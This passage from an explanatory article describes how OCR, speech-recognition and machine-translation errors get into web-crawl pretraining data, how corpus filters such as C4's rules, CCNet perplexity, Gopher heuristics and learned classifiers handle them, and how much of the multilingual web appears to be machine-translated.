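# Corrupted machine-generated text in web crawls and its effects on pretrained models

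## How machine-produced text enters a training corpus

A large language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. People typed much of that text directly, but machines converted some of it from another form. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns a recording into a transcript, and machine translation (MT) turns text in one language into text in another. All three make mistakes, and models then train on those mistakes along with everything else. Text written by chatbots is a separate subject because chatbots compose new text, whereas the output of OCR, ASR and MT can be checked against an original.

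### From web page to training text

Suppose a local history society scans an old newspaper and puts the OCR text on a web page that also has a menu, a cookie notice and some links. One line of the newspaper reads "The doctor gave Reid a prescription."

Most builders of training sets start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. *AICC* (2025), a paper on one such training set, calls it the "de facto foundation" for large pretraining corpora. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, which is too much to read by hand. The archive keeps the society's page as raw HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and that code need not record that a machine produced the text.

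Next, an extractor pulls the readable text out of the HTML and is meant to leave out menus. This step can garble a page even if a person wrote every word of it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three popular extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) and then through one fixed filtering procedure. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Resiliparse sometimes ran table columns together, trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells, and jusText generally removed tables altogether. When the researchers trained models on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables, the scores on a test of questions about tables were 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText.

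Quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, then select which documents or lines to keep. They remove a lot of junk but let a fair amount of machine output through. Deduplication removes near-copies. Software splits the remaining text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and predicts as single units. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the corpus has "doclor" where the newspaper had "doctor", the procedure treats "doclor" as correct because it has no access to the newspaper.

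Dataset builders collect some machine output deliberately, outside web crawls. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including books and newspapers scanned by libraries and the transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained only on English text from before 1931, none of it born digital. Learning efficiency with conventional OCR was 30% of that with human transcriptions.

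### What each machine gets wrong

*REVISE* (Shim, Hong and Lim, 2026) sorts OCR errors into errors in characters, word boundaries and the reading order of columns. Character errors occur when the software confuses characters that look alike. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists t and l, I and 1, O and 0, and a and u as frequent confusions, and gives a Spanish example in which "destruyéndolo" became "deslruyéiiidolo". Milder errors are easy to find in real collections. One sentence that Langlais and colleagues print from their scanned books has "irom" for "from" and "tho" for "the".

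In some OCR output, spacing errors are at least as common as wrong letters. In the book collection used in *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021), 54% of the errors were words wrongly split in two, 43% were wrong words, and 3% were words run together. These figures come from one set of old books and would differ for other material, such as clean modern office documents.

Column errors look different because they can leave every word spelled correctly. If one column says "The doctor gave Reid a prescription." and the next says "Rain fell over the harbour all night", software that reads straight across the page could produce "The doctor gave Rain fell over Reid a prescription. the harbour all night."

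Speech recognition errors follow sound rather than letter shapes. For *MERLOT*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 6 million YouTube videos with their automatic transcripts, and first had to deal with the transcripts' flaws. YouTube's system left out punctuation and capitals, and replaced rare words and names with more common words that sound similar. It also sometimes tried to translate foreign speech into English, which added translation errors to the transcription errors and occasionally produced nonsense. When the researchers checked 100 videos by hand, 14 were not mainly in English, and at least one translated transcript was only loosely related to what people said. Some recognisers also insert whole phrases where nobody is speaking.

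Machine translation makes errors when a word or idiom has no single counterpart in the other language. The software may translate an idiom word by word, or choose the wrong sense of an ambiguous word such as the French "ordonnance", which can mean a doctor's prescription or an official order.

Now suppose that the history society also posts a video in which someone reads the newspaper aloud, and that a French website carries the story and offers an automatic English version. The same sentence might come out like this:

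| Route | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The doctor gave Reid a prescription. |
| OCR | The doclor guve Reid a pre scription. |
| ASR | the doctor gave read a prescription |
| MT, from French | The doctor gave Reid an order. |

### Character and word error rates

The usual measure of such damage is the error rate. It is the smallest number of edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) needed to turn the damaged text back into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text.

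The character error rate counts single-character edits. The OCR version needs three: changing l to t in "doclor", changing u to a in "guve", and deleting the space in "pre scription". The correct sentence has 36 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so the character error rate is 3/36, or about 8%.

The word error rate is based on edits to whole words. "Doclor" and "guve" each need one substitution. "Pre scription." is two words where there should be one, so it needs a substitution and a deletion. The correct text has six words, so these four edits give a word error rate of 4/6, or about 67%.

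Word error rates are typically higher than character error rates, though the short sentence exaggerates the gap here between 8% and 67%. One wrong character makes a whole word wrong, and a stray space inside a word makes that word wrong and adds another. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures characters or words.

Word error rate also depends on what the scorer ignores. The ASR version scores 50% if capitals and punctuation count, and 17% if they don't. The translated version scores 33%, half the rate of the OCR version, but it is the only one of the three that would mislead a reader about what the doctor did.

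### Broken words and tokens

A tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a sample of text before the model's training begins. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units, such as single characters, and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

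A damaged word is usually a rare string, which a tokeniser may split into several tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how various tokenisers split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro". Shim and colleagues list swapped letters like these among the character errors in OCR. The GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 tokenisers both keep "doctor" as one token, but GPT-2's splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Each token has its own learned vector (a list of numbers that represents it), so what the model has learned about "doctor" does not carry over directly to the fragments. Developers usually set the length of training in tokens, so a corpus full of broken words also fits less text into the same number of tokens.

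Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers and asked them easy questions, with and without errors in the wording. OCR-style misreadings lowered accuracy by an average of 16% in English and 24% in Chinese, relative to the clean questions. The model that reads text byte by byte has no whole-word tokens to break, but it still lost 18% in English, so splitting can't fully explain the drop. The experiment also put the errors in the questions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of errors in training text.

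### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. For example, if a model reading "The doctor gave Reid" gives "doctor" a probability of 0.25, "gave" 0.5 and "Reid" 0.125, the negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39.

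Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e to the power 1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose the text has "doctro" instead of "doctor", split into two tokens, and the model gives "doct" a probability of 0.01 and "ro" 0.02. With four tokens to average over, the loss rises to 2.82 and the perplexity to about 17. Perplexity can serve as a filter because damaged text tends to score high. Zellers and colleagues had a language model clean up each transcript in stretches of up to 512 tokens, and discarded the whole video if any stretch had a perplexity above 200.

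Within one training run on one kind of text, a lower loss is often a reasonable sign of a better model, but it can mislead. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular task, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting boilerplate. Loss also depends on the text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and a model that scores well on it may have learned very little. Comparing losses between tokenisers is unreliable because the averages are over different units, which is one reason some researchers, including Levine and colleagues, measure bits per byte of text.

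Finally, many tests only count whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40. If further training raises the right answer's probability to 0.35 and leaves the wrong one's unchanged, the loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 1.05, but the model still gets the question wrong. Loss can also get worse without changing the ranking of the answers.

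### Visible and fluent errors

The OCR version of the doctor's sentence contains a visible error, meaning one that leaves text looking damaged, and a spelling checker would flag it. The translated version contains a fluent error, which leaves a well-formed sentence with a different meaning from the source. A perplexity filter has a decent chance of catching "doclor" but almost no chance of catching "an order", since doctors do give orders and the sentence is ordinary English.

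OCR can produce fluent errors, like those of machine translation, as well as visible ones, as Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) show in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*. They compared two systems on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, mainly to see what kinds of errors each made. The systems were TrOCR, which was built specifically for OCR, and Qwen, a general vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Qwen was more accurate, with a character error rate of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05%. But where the print was hard to read, Qwen tended to produce something plausible. It changed "Rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning, and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains". TrOCR's errors stayed closer to the shapes on the page, even when the result was not a word.

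The researchers counted an error as a real-word error if the result appeared in a word list built from historical texts, and as a non-word error otherwise. A substantial share of both systems' errors were real words, which a dictionary check cannot catch. The overall shares did not clearly differ between the two systems, so the evidence for a contrast comes more from examples like those above than from the counts.

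Real-word errors and fluent errors overlap but are not the same. An error is fluent if it can't be detected without comparing the text to the original, which depends partly on who or what is checking. "The doctor gave read a prescription" contains only real words, but any reader can tell it is wrong. The interleaved newspaper columns also pass a spelling check, but they are nearly unreadable.

A recogniser that relies more on patterns in language will produce fewer strings like "doclor", but its errors are more likely to read well. Levine and colleagues ran into this with their pre-1931 corpus, where OCR systems based on vision-language models were more accurate than the older software but inserted modern facts into the old texts.

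## Patents in the C4 corpus: what ordinary web filters let through

In 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google filtered that April's snapshot of Common Crawl to try to keep only clean, natural English. They named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and trained the T5 family of language models on it. They published the cleaning rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Recreating the corpus from the published scripts cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues released a copy that anyone could download and described its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

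The snapshot's pages identified as English held 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4's filtering rules kept 156 billion of them, about 11%. Yet Google Patents supplied more of the remaining text than any other website, and many of its pages come from OCR, machine translation or both.

### How the patents came to light

Each document in C4 comes from one web address, so Dodge and colleagues could rank websites by the number of tokens they contributed. Google Patents came first, and a second patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia and large newspapers also ranked high.

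The evidence for machine translation was indirect. Patent offices set the language of filing (a Japanese patent has to be in Japanese), and according to Google's help page, its software translates patents into English if they exist only in other languages. An English page for a Japanese patent is therefore probably a machine translation. The researchers counted the patents by office and found that more than ten percent came from offices that require a language other than English.

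The counts from Dodge and colleagues add up to 90,671 patents, of which 70,489 (78%) are from the United States. Japan, China, South Korea and five smaller offices that require a language other than English account for 9,588, or 10.6%, which supports the published figure. Dodge and colleagues call that figure an upper bound because many offices also accept a translation from the applicant. But it leaves out 4,583 patents from the European Patent Office, which takes French and German as well as English, and 2,154 from the World Intellectual Property Organization, which takes various languages. One of the two translated patents they give as examples, a German one, is from the World Intellectual Property Organization. If every patent from these two bodies and from the 48 smallest offices were also a translation, the share would be 19%, so that is a safer upper bound.

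Many patents began as paper, so older American patents went through OCR. Some older foreign patents went through OCR and then machine translation, which can hide OCR errors. If OCR misreads one German word as another, the translation software may produce a valid English word with the wrong meaning, leaving no visible sign of the mistake. Dodge and colleagues did not count the patents that went through OCR.

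The audit also did not include grading the translations or training models with and without the patents, so it provides no evidence of harm. The patents make up only about one in 4,000 of C4's 365 million documents. Their site ranks first because the rest of the corpus is spread over a huge number of sites, and presumably because patents are long.

### C4's rules for lines and pages

Raffel and colleagues kept a line only if it had at least three words, ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and did not contain the word "Javascript". They dropped any page that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of obscene terms. They also kept only one copy of each repeated three-sentence passage.

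The line rule keeps lines that have enough words and end in a full stop, so it keeps both "The doclor guve Reid a pre scription." and the mistranslation "The doctor gave Reid an order." It removes the speech recogniser's version, "the doctor gave read a prescription", only because that line has no full stop. It would also remove an unpunctuated transcript with every word right, and would keep one with errors if the recogniser added punctuation.

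OCR text can also fail the filters for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If it keeps the line breaks of the printed page, most lines end mid-sentence, and the rule requiring end punctuation deletes them. A single round bracket misread as a curly one removes the whole page. These rules were meant to remove menus and code, and a translated patent in full paragraphs passes them easily.

*OLMoASR* (2025), which describes a set of open speech recognition models, reports other surface signs of automatic transcription: many machine-made transcripts on the web are almost entirely in lower case or in capitals, and some repeat the same line. The final filter removed transcripts with repeated lines or mostly capitals, but it cannot detect a wrong word in a normally formatted transcript.

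### Language identification

A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in each language it covers. For C4, Raffel and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.99 for English. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a method for extracting text in many languages from Common Crawl, used a looser cut-off. It assigned each page to the most probable of 176 languages and discarded the page if that language's score was 0.5 or lower.

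The language identifier used to filter C4 works from short sequences of letters. Light OCR damage leaves most of these intact, so the page still looks like English, but a page of near-random characters may well fall below the cut-off. Sound-alike mistakes in a transcript are normally English words, so they have little effect on the score.

C4's English test would have excluded a Japanese patent in the original, but it lets in the machine translation, which is the opposite of the desired effect.

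The order of the steps also matters. Wenzek and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, before identifying languages. English cookie notices and menus on pages in other languages had led the identifier to label some of those pages English or to find no clear language. Low-resource languages, which have little text, gained the most from this order.

### Perplexity under a reference model

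CCNet's other filter compares each page with Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. The model predicts each token from the four before it, which is crude but very fast. For tokens with probabilities p1 to pn, the perplexity works out as

(p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Wenzek and colleagues then split the text in each language into three equal parts by perplexity: head (lowest), middle and tail (highest). They trained word vectors on each part and tested them on analogy questions. The English vectors scored 77.9 when trained on the head and 62.0 when trained on the tail, so lower perplexity goes with more useful text.

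A model small enough to work by hand shows what the score can detect. Let it predict each word from just the one before, with a probability equal to the number of times the pair occurs in some reference text divided by the number of times the first word occurs. If "gave" occurs 1,000 times and "Reid" follows it once, the probability of "Reid" after "gave" is 0.001. A pair that never occurs gets 0.0001, because a zero would make the perplexity infinite. With invented but reasonable figures, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the four versions come out as follows:

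| Version | Probability of each word after the first | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original: the doctor gave Reid a prescription | 0.01, 0.02, 0.001, 0.01, 0.002 | 190 |
| OCR: the doclor guve Reid a pre scription | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 4,642 |
| ASR: the doctor gave read a prescription | 0.01, 0.02, 0.0001, 0.03, 0.002 | 242 |
| MT: the doctor gave Reid an order | 0.01, 0.02, 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 | 138 |

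Only the OCR version stands out. The transcript has one odd pair, "gave read", but "read a" is common enough to offset most of its effect on the score. The mistranslation scores better than the correct sentence because "an order" is a more common phrase than "a prescription". A larger model would do better on the transcript, but not much better on the mistranslation.

Averaging also makes scattered OCR errors harder to detect. In a paragraph of 100 word pairs with a perplexity of 190, one damaged word affects two pairs and raises the perplexity to about 206. A long patent with an error every few lines could easily score better than a correctly spelled forum post.

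### Symbol and repetition rules

Other filters count features of the text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, lists rules of this kind that many later pipelines have copied. The table gives some of them, each with a kind of machine error that might trigger it.

| A page fails if | Error that could cause this |
|---|---|
| it has fewer than 50 words | a nearly blank scan |
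| its words average under 3 or over 10 characters | OCR that puts a space after every letter, or leaves spaces out |
| it has more than one hash sign, or one ellipsis, per ten words | specks on a page read as dots |
| fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter | stains or tables read as symbols and digits |
| it has fewer than two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | text garbled almost beyond reading |
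| more than 30% of its lines are duplicates | a recogniser stuck in a loop |

Ordinary OCR damage is far too mild to trigger most of these filters. In the doctor's sentence, the split in "pre scription" lowers the average word length from 5 letters to about 4.3, and every word still contains letters. Mistranslations and misheard words don't affect the counts.

The repetition rules have become more useful with newer software. The thirteen rules cover repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases; for example, a page fails if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10% of its characters. Perplexity is a poor substitute because repetitive text scores well on it, which is one reason Gopher's developers decided against ranking pages by likelihood.

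The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in OCR by vision-language models, which tend to get stuck repeating text on blank, unclear or crowded pages. The developers measure how far the end of each page's text can be compressed, since repeated text compresses to almost nothing. They find blank pages by checking the scanned image instead of the text, because the OCR model sometimes writes text for an empty page. A filter that checks only the text is unlikely to catch this output if it reads well.

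Gopher's developers applied these quality rules only to their own web collection. They did not apply them to C4, which supplied about a tenth of the training text, or to the books and news.

More recent pipelines for scanned material add checks aimed at OCR errors. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Its filters combine rules like Gopher's with perplexity under a Wikipedia model, an OCR quality score, and limits on odd capitals, fragmented words and special characters. These checks cover far more of the visible errors, but most of them still miss a wrong word that is spelled correctly.

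### Learned quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to rate new pages. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built one to select well-written pages for *GAPERON*, a project to train open French and English language models. Many developers select for educational value instead, but Godey and colleagues thought this made models too specialised in the subjects that benchmarks test.

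Llama 3.1 70B, a large model, labeled 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, following instructions that covered accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A much smaller model then learned to predict the labels, since running the large one over billions of pages would have cost too much.

In a check on 10,000 documents, the small model agreed with the large one 81% of the time, but it was weaker on bad text. Of the 1,462 documents that Llama had labelled low, it rated 463 medium and 77 high, so a filter that removed only the documents it rated low would have kept 37% of them. It also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it could not detect OCR damage further down in a patent with a clean opening.

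For English, Godey and colleagues took the documents rated high, which held 1.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion tokens, then kept only those scoring in the top tenth of the whole collection. For French, they combined the ratings with CCNet-style perplexity groups. In a small trial, they trained four models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on different English selections. The model trained on the top tenth did about as well as the one trained on a well-known educational selection, and both did better than the one trained on unfiltered text.

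The full-size models had more mixed results. A separate language model used as a judge often rated their continuations of stories, news and scientific abstracts above those of comparable models. But the full-size models did worse on standard benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68% on the English tests, compared with 78% for OLMo 2, an open model of similar size.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the filter, because the models differed in training data, length of training and much else. The judge came from the same Llama family as the model that produced the quality labels, so it may have favored the same kinds of text. Godey and colleagues also found that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, which could have raised rival models' test scores. The experiment does suggest that "quality" depends heavily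 on who defines it, and that better prose and better test scores can require different data.

It provides less evidence about machine errors, which Godey and colleagues did not test separately. A classifier that has learned about grammar should catch badly broken OCR and clumsy word-for-word translation. Llama's instructions also mentioned factual accuracy, so a glaring falsehood might get a low rating. But neither model had the originals of translated or scanned pages, and nothing in the sentence "The doctor gave Reid an order" would have led either model to lower its rating.

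### Language models that write the cleaning rules

Removing a whole page for a few bad lines wastes text, so some developers now edit pages instead. In Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, language models find the defects and also write the instructions for fixing them. The system, DataEvolve, works in rounds:

1. One model reads 100 sample documents and lists what is wrong with them, such as broken equations or corrupted symbols.
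2. A second model turns the list into cleaning instructions.
3. A third model follows the instructions on 500 documents.
4. A fourth compares 50 of the results with the uncleaned versions, scores them from 1 to 10 and notes any defects that remain.

The next round starts from the best instructions so far and the longer list of defects. Mi and colleagues ran 30 rounds for each of eight categories of academic web text, then used the best instructions to clean 672 billion tokens, which left 504 billion. Most of the changes deleted web clutter or fixed formatting. The better instructions used definite thresholds, listed things to preserve (such as drug names and proofs), and called for deleting doubtful fragments rather than guessing what they should say. Deletion is sensible for OCR text, where a wrong guess can replace an obvious error with one that reads fluently.

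They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of each version. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 with raw text to 44.13 with cleaned text. Text cleaned with instructions that had scored lower during the search gave only 41.20, so the size of the gain depended on the instructions given to the language model.

About 88% of the total gain came from four multiple-choice tests, two of them medical. The model trained on raw text scored close to random guessing on all four, so part of the gain may reflect learning how to answer such questions at all. Still, the comparison is stronger evidence that cleaning helps than the GAPERON benchmarks are, because it directly compared raw and cleaned versions of the same text. It doesn't separate the benefit of fixing OCR or translation errors from that of deleting menus and advertisements.

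DataEvolve also has the usual difficulty with fluent errors. Its judge compares the cleaned page with the crawled page, so if the crawled page is a mistranslation, a faithful cleaning preserves the errors. Finding them requires detectors built for machine translation or access to the source text.

### Good text lost by mistake

Filters that score text by its resemblance to ordinary modern prose penalise anything else. Wenzek and colleagues found valid text in CCNet's high-perplexity tail, including chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, so they kept the tail. Gopher's developers avoided quality classifiers partly because one trained on a "gold" source such as Wikipedia might remove dialects.

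The best-measured loss from C4's filtering came from its list of banned obscene words. Dodge and colleagues sorted documents by variety of English with a model trained on tweets, so the categories are rough. The list removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups dealt with medicine, science and law. The list targeted offensive text, so these figures don't measure how much useful text the other filters removed.

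Filters meant to catch OCR errors can wrongly flag texts with old spelling and vocabulary. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the developers scored documents by how garbled they looked against a vocabulary from the modern web. The score flagged 29% of a collection of classical texts that were readable. Of ten scanned documents that it passed, three had interleaved columns. The developers stopped using the score on the classical texts and applied a stricter threshold to books and scans.

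Deleting whole documents discards an especially large amount of good text when the corruption is spread thinly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918. Simple character checks estimated that about 1.6% of words in the scanned part were corrupted. No document was mostly noise, so the pipeline filters individual lines.

Even careful editing can lower a model's scores. The DataEvolve model lost 3.1 points on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and smaller amounts on tests of social and physical common sense. Mi and colleagues suspect that cleaning removed informal language.

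In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether filtering is worthwhile. They applied five standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl in all languages. A filter based on common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens, one based on repetition kept 45.3%, and one based on language identification kept 28.2%. Two full pipelines kept 13% and 2.1%. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample for long enough.

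That result is not yet a reason to stop filtering. The sample had only 670 million tokens, and Mohri and colleagues estimate that the same reversal for a 240-trillion-token crawl would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. But if they are right about the direction of the effect, standard filters target the wrong errors. Mohri and colleagues expect obvious junk to do little harm to large models. They expect more harm from false statements that look like good text, such as many pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France.

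They did not train a model on such statements, but they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting documents were more than ten times as common as contradicting ones. This is reassuring about well-known facts, which appear on many pages, but a detail in a translated patent may appear on only one.

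## Machine-translated pages: how common they are and whether detectors find them

Ordinary web filters keep most machine translation that reads well, so the amount in a crawl matters. Pages are rarely labeled as machine-translated, so Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for indirect evidence by counting how many languages each sentence appears in and checking whether the translations get worse as that number grows. The paper did not find that 57% of the web is machine-translated, though people often cite it for that claim.

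### Grouping sentences across languages

The researchers started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs. Its builders extracted the pairs from Common Crawl using LASER, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. If a French sentence and an English one have unusually similar numbers, they count as a translation pair and get a score for how closely they match.

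Pairs alone don't show whether a sentence exists in two languages or in twenty. To find out, Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups:

1. They took the pairs in order, from the strongest match to the weakest.
2. If neither sentence was in a group yet, the pair started a new one.
3. If one sentence was already in a group, the other joined it.
4. If both were already in groups, the pair changed nothing.
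5. At the end, they kept only one sentence per language in each group, which removed near-copies that differed mainly in punctuation or capitals.

Suppose the English sentence "The doctor gave Reid a prescription" has a strong match in French, and the French sentence has a slightly weaker match in German. The first pair starts a group, and the second adds the German sentence to it. A still weaker match between the English and German sentences adds nothing, so the result is one group with three languages.

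The merging left 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages, spread over 2.19 billion groups.

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% |

### What the 57% figure counts

The last three rows add up to 57.1%, the share of sentences in the collection that belong to groups of three or more languages. The collection includes only sentences that had a match in another language, so the denominator excludes the large amount of web text that nobody has translated.

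Thompson and colleagues also compared the collection with all the unique sentences in the crawl snapshots it came from. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had a match in any other language. Even if all the matched English sentences were machine translations, they would make up less than a tenth of the English total, and many of them must be originals.

The 57.1% also includes original sentences. If each of the 820 million groups with three or more languages contains one original, the remaining sentences in those groups total about 2.8 billion, or 44% of the collection. Human translators wrote some of these. The 57.1% also leaves out some machine translation in groups of two languages. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of machine translation, even within the collection.

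Machine translation appears to be much more common in small languages than in English. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text belonged to translation groups spanning 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in low-resource languages. That seems likely, but they had total sentence counts for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. The collection also dates from 2021 at the latest, before chatbots made translation easier, so today's shares could be quite different.

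### From low quality to machine translation

A sentence that exists in eight languages may well have been translated by professionals. The European Union, for example, employs translators to publish its laws in 24 languages. The number of languages alone isn't enough to identify machine translation, so Thompson and colleagues also measured translation quality.

They used CometQE, a model that scores a translation by comparing it with the other sentence in the pair, without a human reference translation. They applied it to samples of a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The average score was 74.5 in groups of two languages, 72.7 in groups of three or four, 70.4 in groups of five to seven, and 68.3 in groups of eight or more. Scores fell in all eight directions, with drops ranging from 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to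 8.8 points (Chinese to English). For French and German, they checked that sentence length alone did not explain the drop.

Software can translate a text into many languages at almost no cost, and the software behind most of the older translations on the web was clearly worse than a professional translator. If quality falls as the number of languages rises, machines probably produced more of the text in the larger groups of translations.

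Bad matching is a possible alternative explanation. A sentence had to match only one member of a group to join it, so two sentences in a large group may never have matched each other directly. Mismatches are common in WikiMatrix, whose builders also matched sentences with LASER. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked sentence pairs from WikiMatrix and found that on average 68% per language were not correct translations. Many had the same structure but different facts, such as an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as the Dutch prime minister.

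A second test by Thompson and colleagues counts against this explanation. They found that LASER rates machine translations as closer to the source than professional human translations, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. The larger groups had higher LASER scores, as expected if they contained more machine translation, whereas more mismatches should have lowered the scores.

LASER's bias, however, could have made ccMatrix pick up machine translations more readily than human ones, which would make the collection unrepresentative of translated text in general. The quality scores also come only from languages with plenty of text. For languages with little text, where the conclusion matters most, it depends on the size of the groups and the assumption that the same pattern holds.

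### What gets translated

Thompson and colleagues also found that text translated into many languages is unusual even before translation. English sentences that appeared in two languages averaged 104 characters, while those that appeared in eight or more averaged 60. The latter were also more predictable, with lower perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, than other sentences of similar length.

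The subject matter also varied with the number of languages in a group. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% of the sentences in groups of two languages to 40.1% in groups of eight or more, while business fell from 10.6% to 6.6% and news from 12.2% to 9.5%.

Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for the sources of 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences. Most came from articles that take little effort or knowledge to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The articles showed no signs of translation into English, so they were probably written in English originally. The researchers suspect that website owners produce such articles cheaply and use software to translate them into many languages to earn advertising money. This is a guess about motive from a small sample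 on one topic, and they say it needs more work.

If this is right, a model for a small language has two problems. Its training text contains translation errors, and it contains a lot of shallow advice translated from English in place of what speakers of the language would write about. Better translation software would fix only the errors. A perplexity filter may make the content problem worse, because it favours predictable text.

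### What readers found in multilingual crawls

Before this statistical work, Kreutzer and colleagues audited datasets by having people read samples. Their 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora. Each corpus was one language's part of one of five public datasets, which included mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. For datasets of paired sentences, they could also mark a translation as wrong.

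Fifteen of the corpora had no correct lines, and 87 had fewer than half. In mC4, much of the text labelled Shona was in Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was in Twi, a language of Ghana. On average, 72% of mC4 lines were correct when each language counts equally, and 93% when languages are weighted by size. This difference helps explain why developers who tested mainly in large languages hadn't noticed the errors.

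The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues does not show how much of the text is machine-translated, which they call an important gap in their analysis. They had no label for text that is in the right language but unnatural, and they told volunteers to forgive translation mistakes when the overall meaning came across, so a stiff but readable machine translation into Shona would have counted as correct.

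Later audits came a little closer to measuring how common machine translation is. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), researchers read documents in 22 languages that they speak. They judged about 10% of the text unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages. Documents from the newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely to seem unnatural as those from the other crawls. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a later release, counts "very obvious machine translation" as unnatural, along with lists of search keywords and pages full of boilerplate. The share of machine translation therefore can't be separated from the rest of the unnatural text, and good machine translation would not be counted at all.

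Reading is also slow and hard for others to repeat. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent audits the Slovak part of a large web dataset by writing tests that label the text. Anyone can rerun such an audit, but each test still depends on some pattern in the text.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

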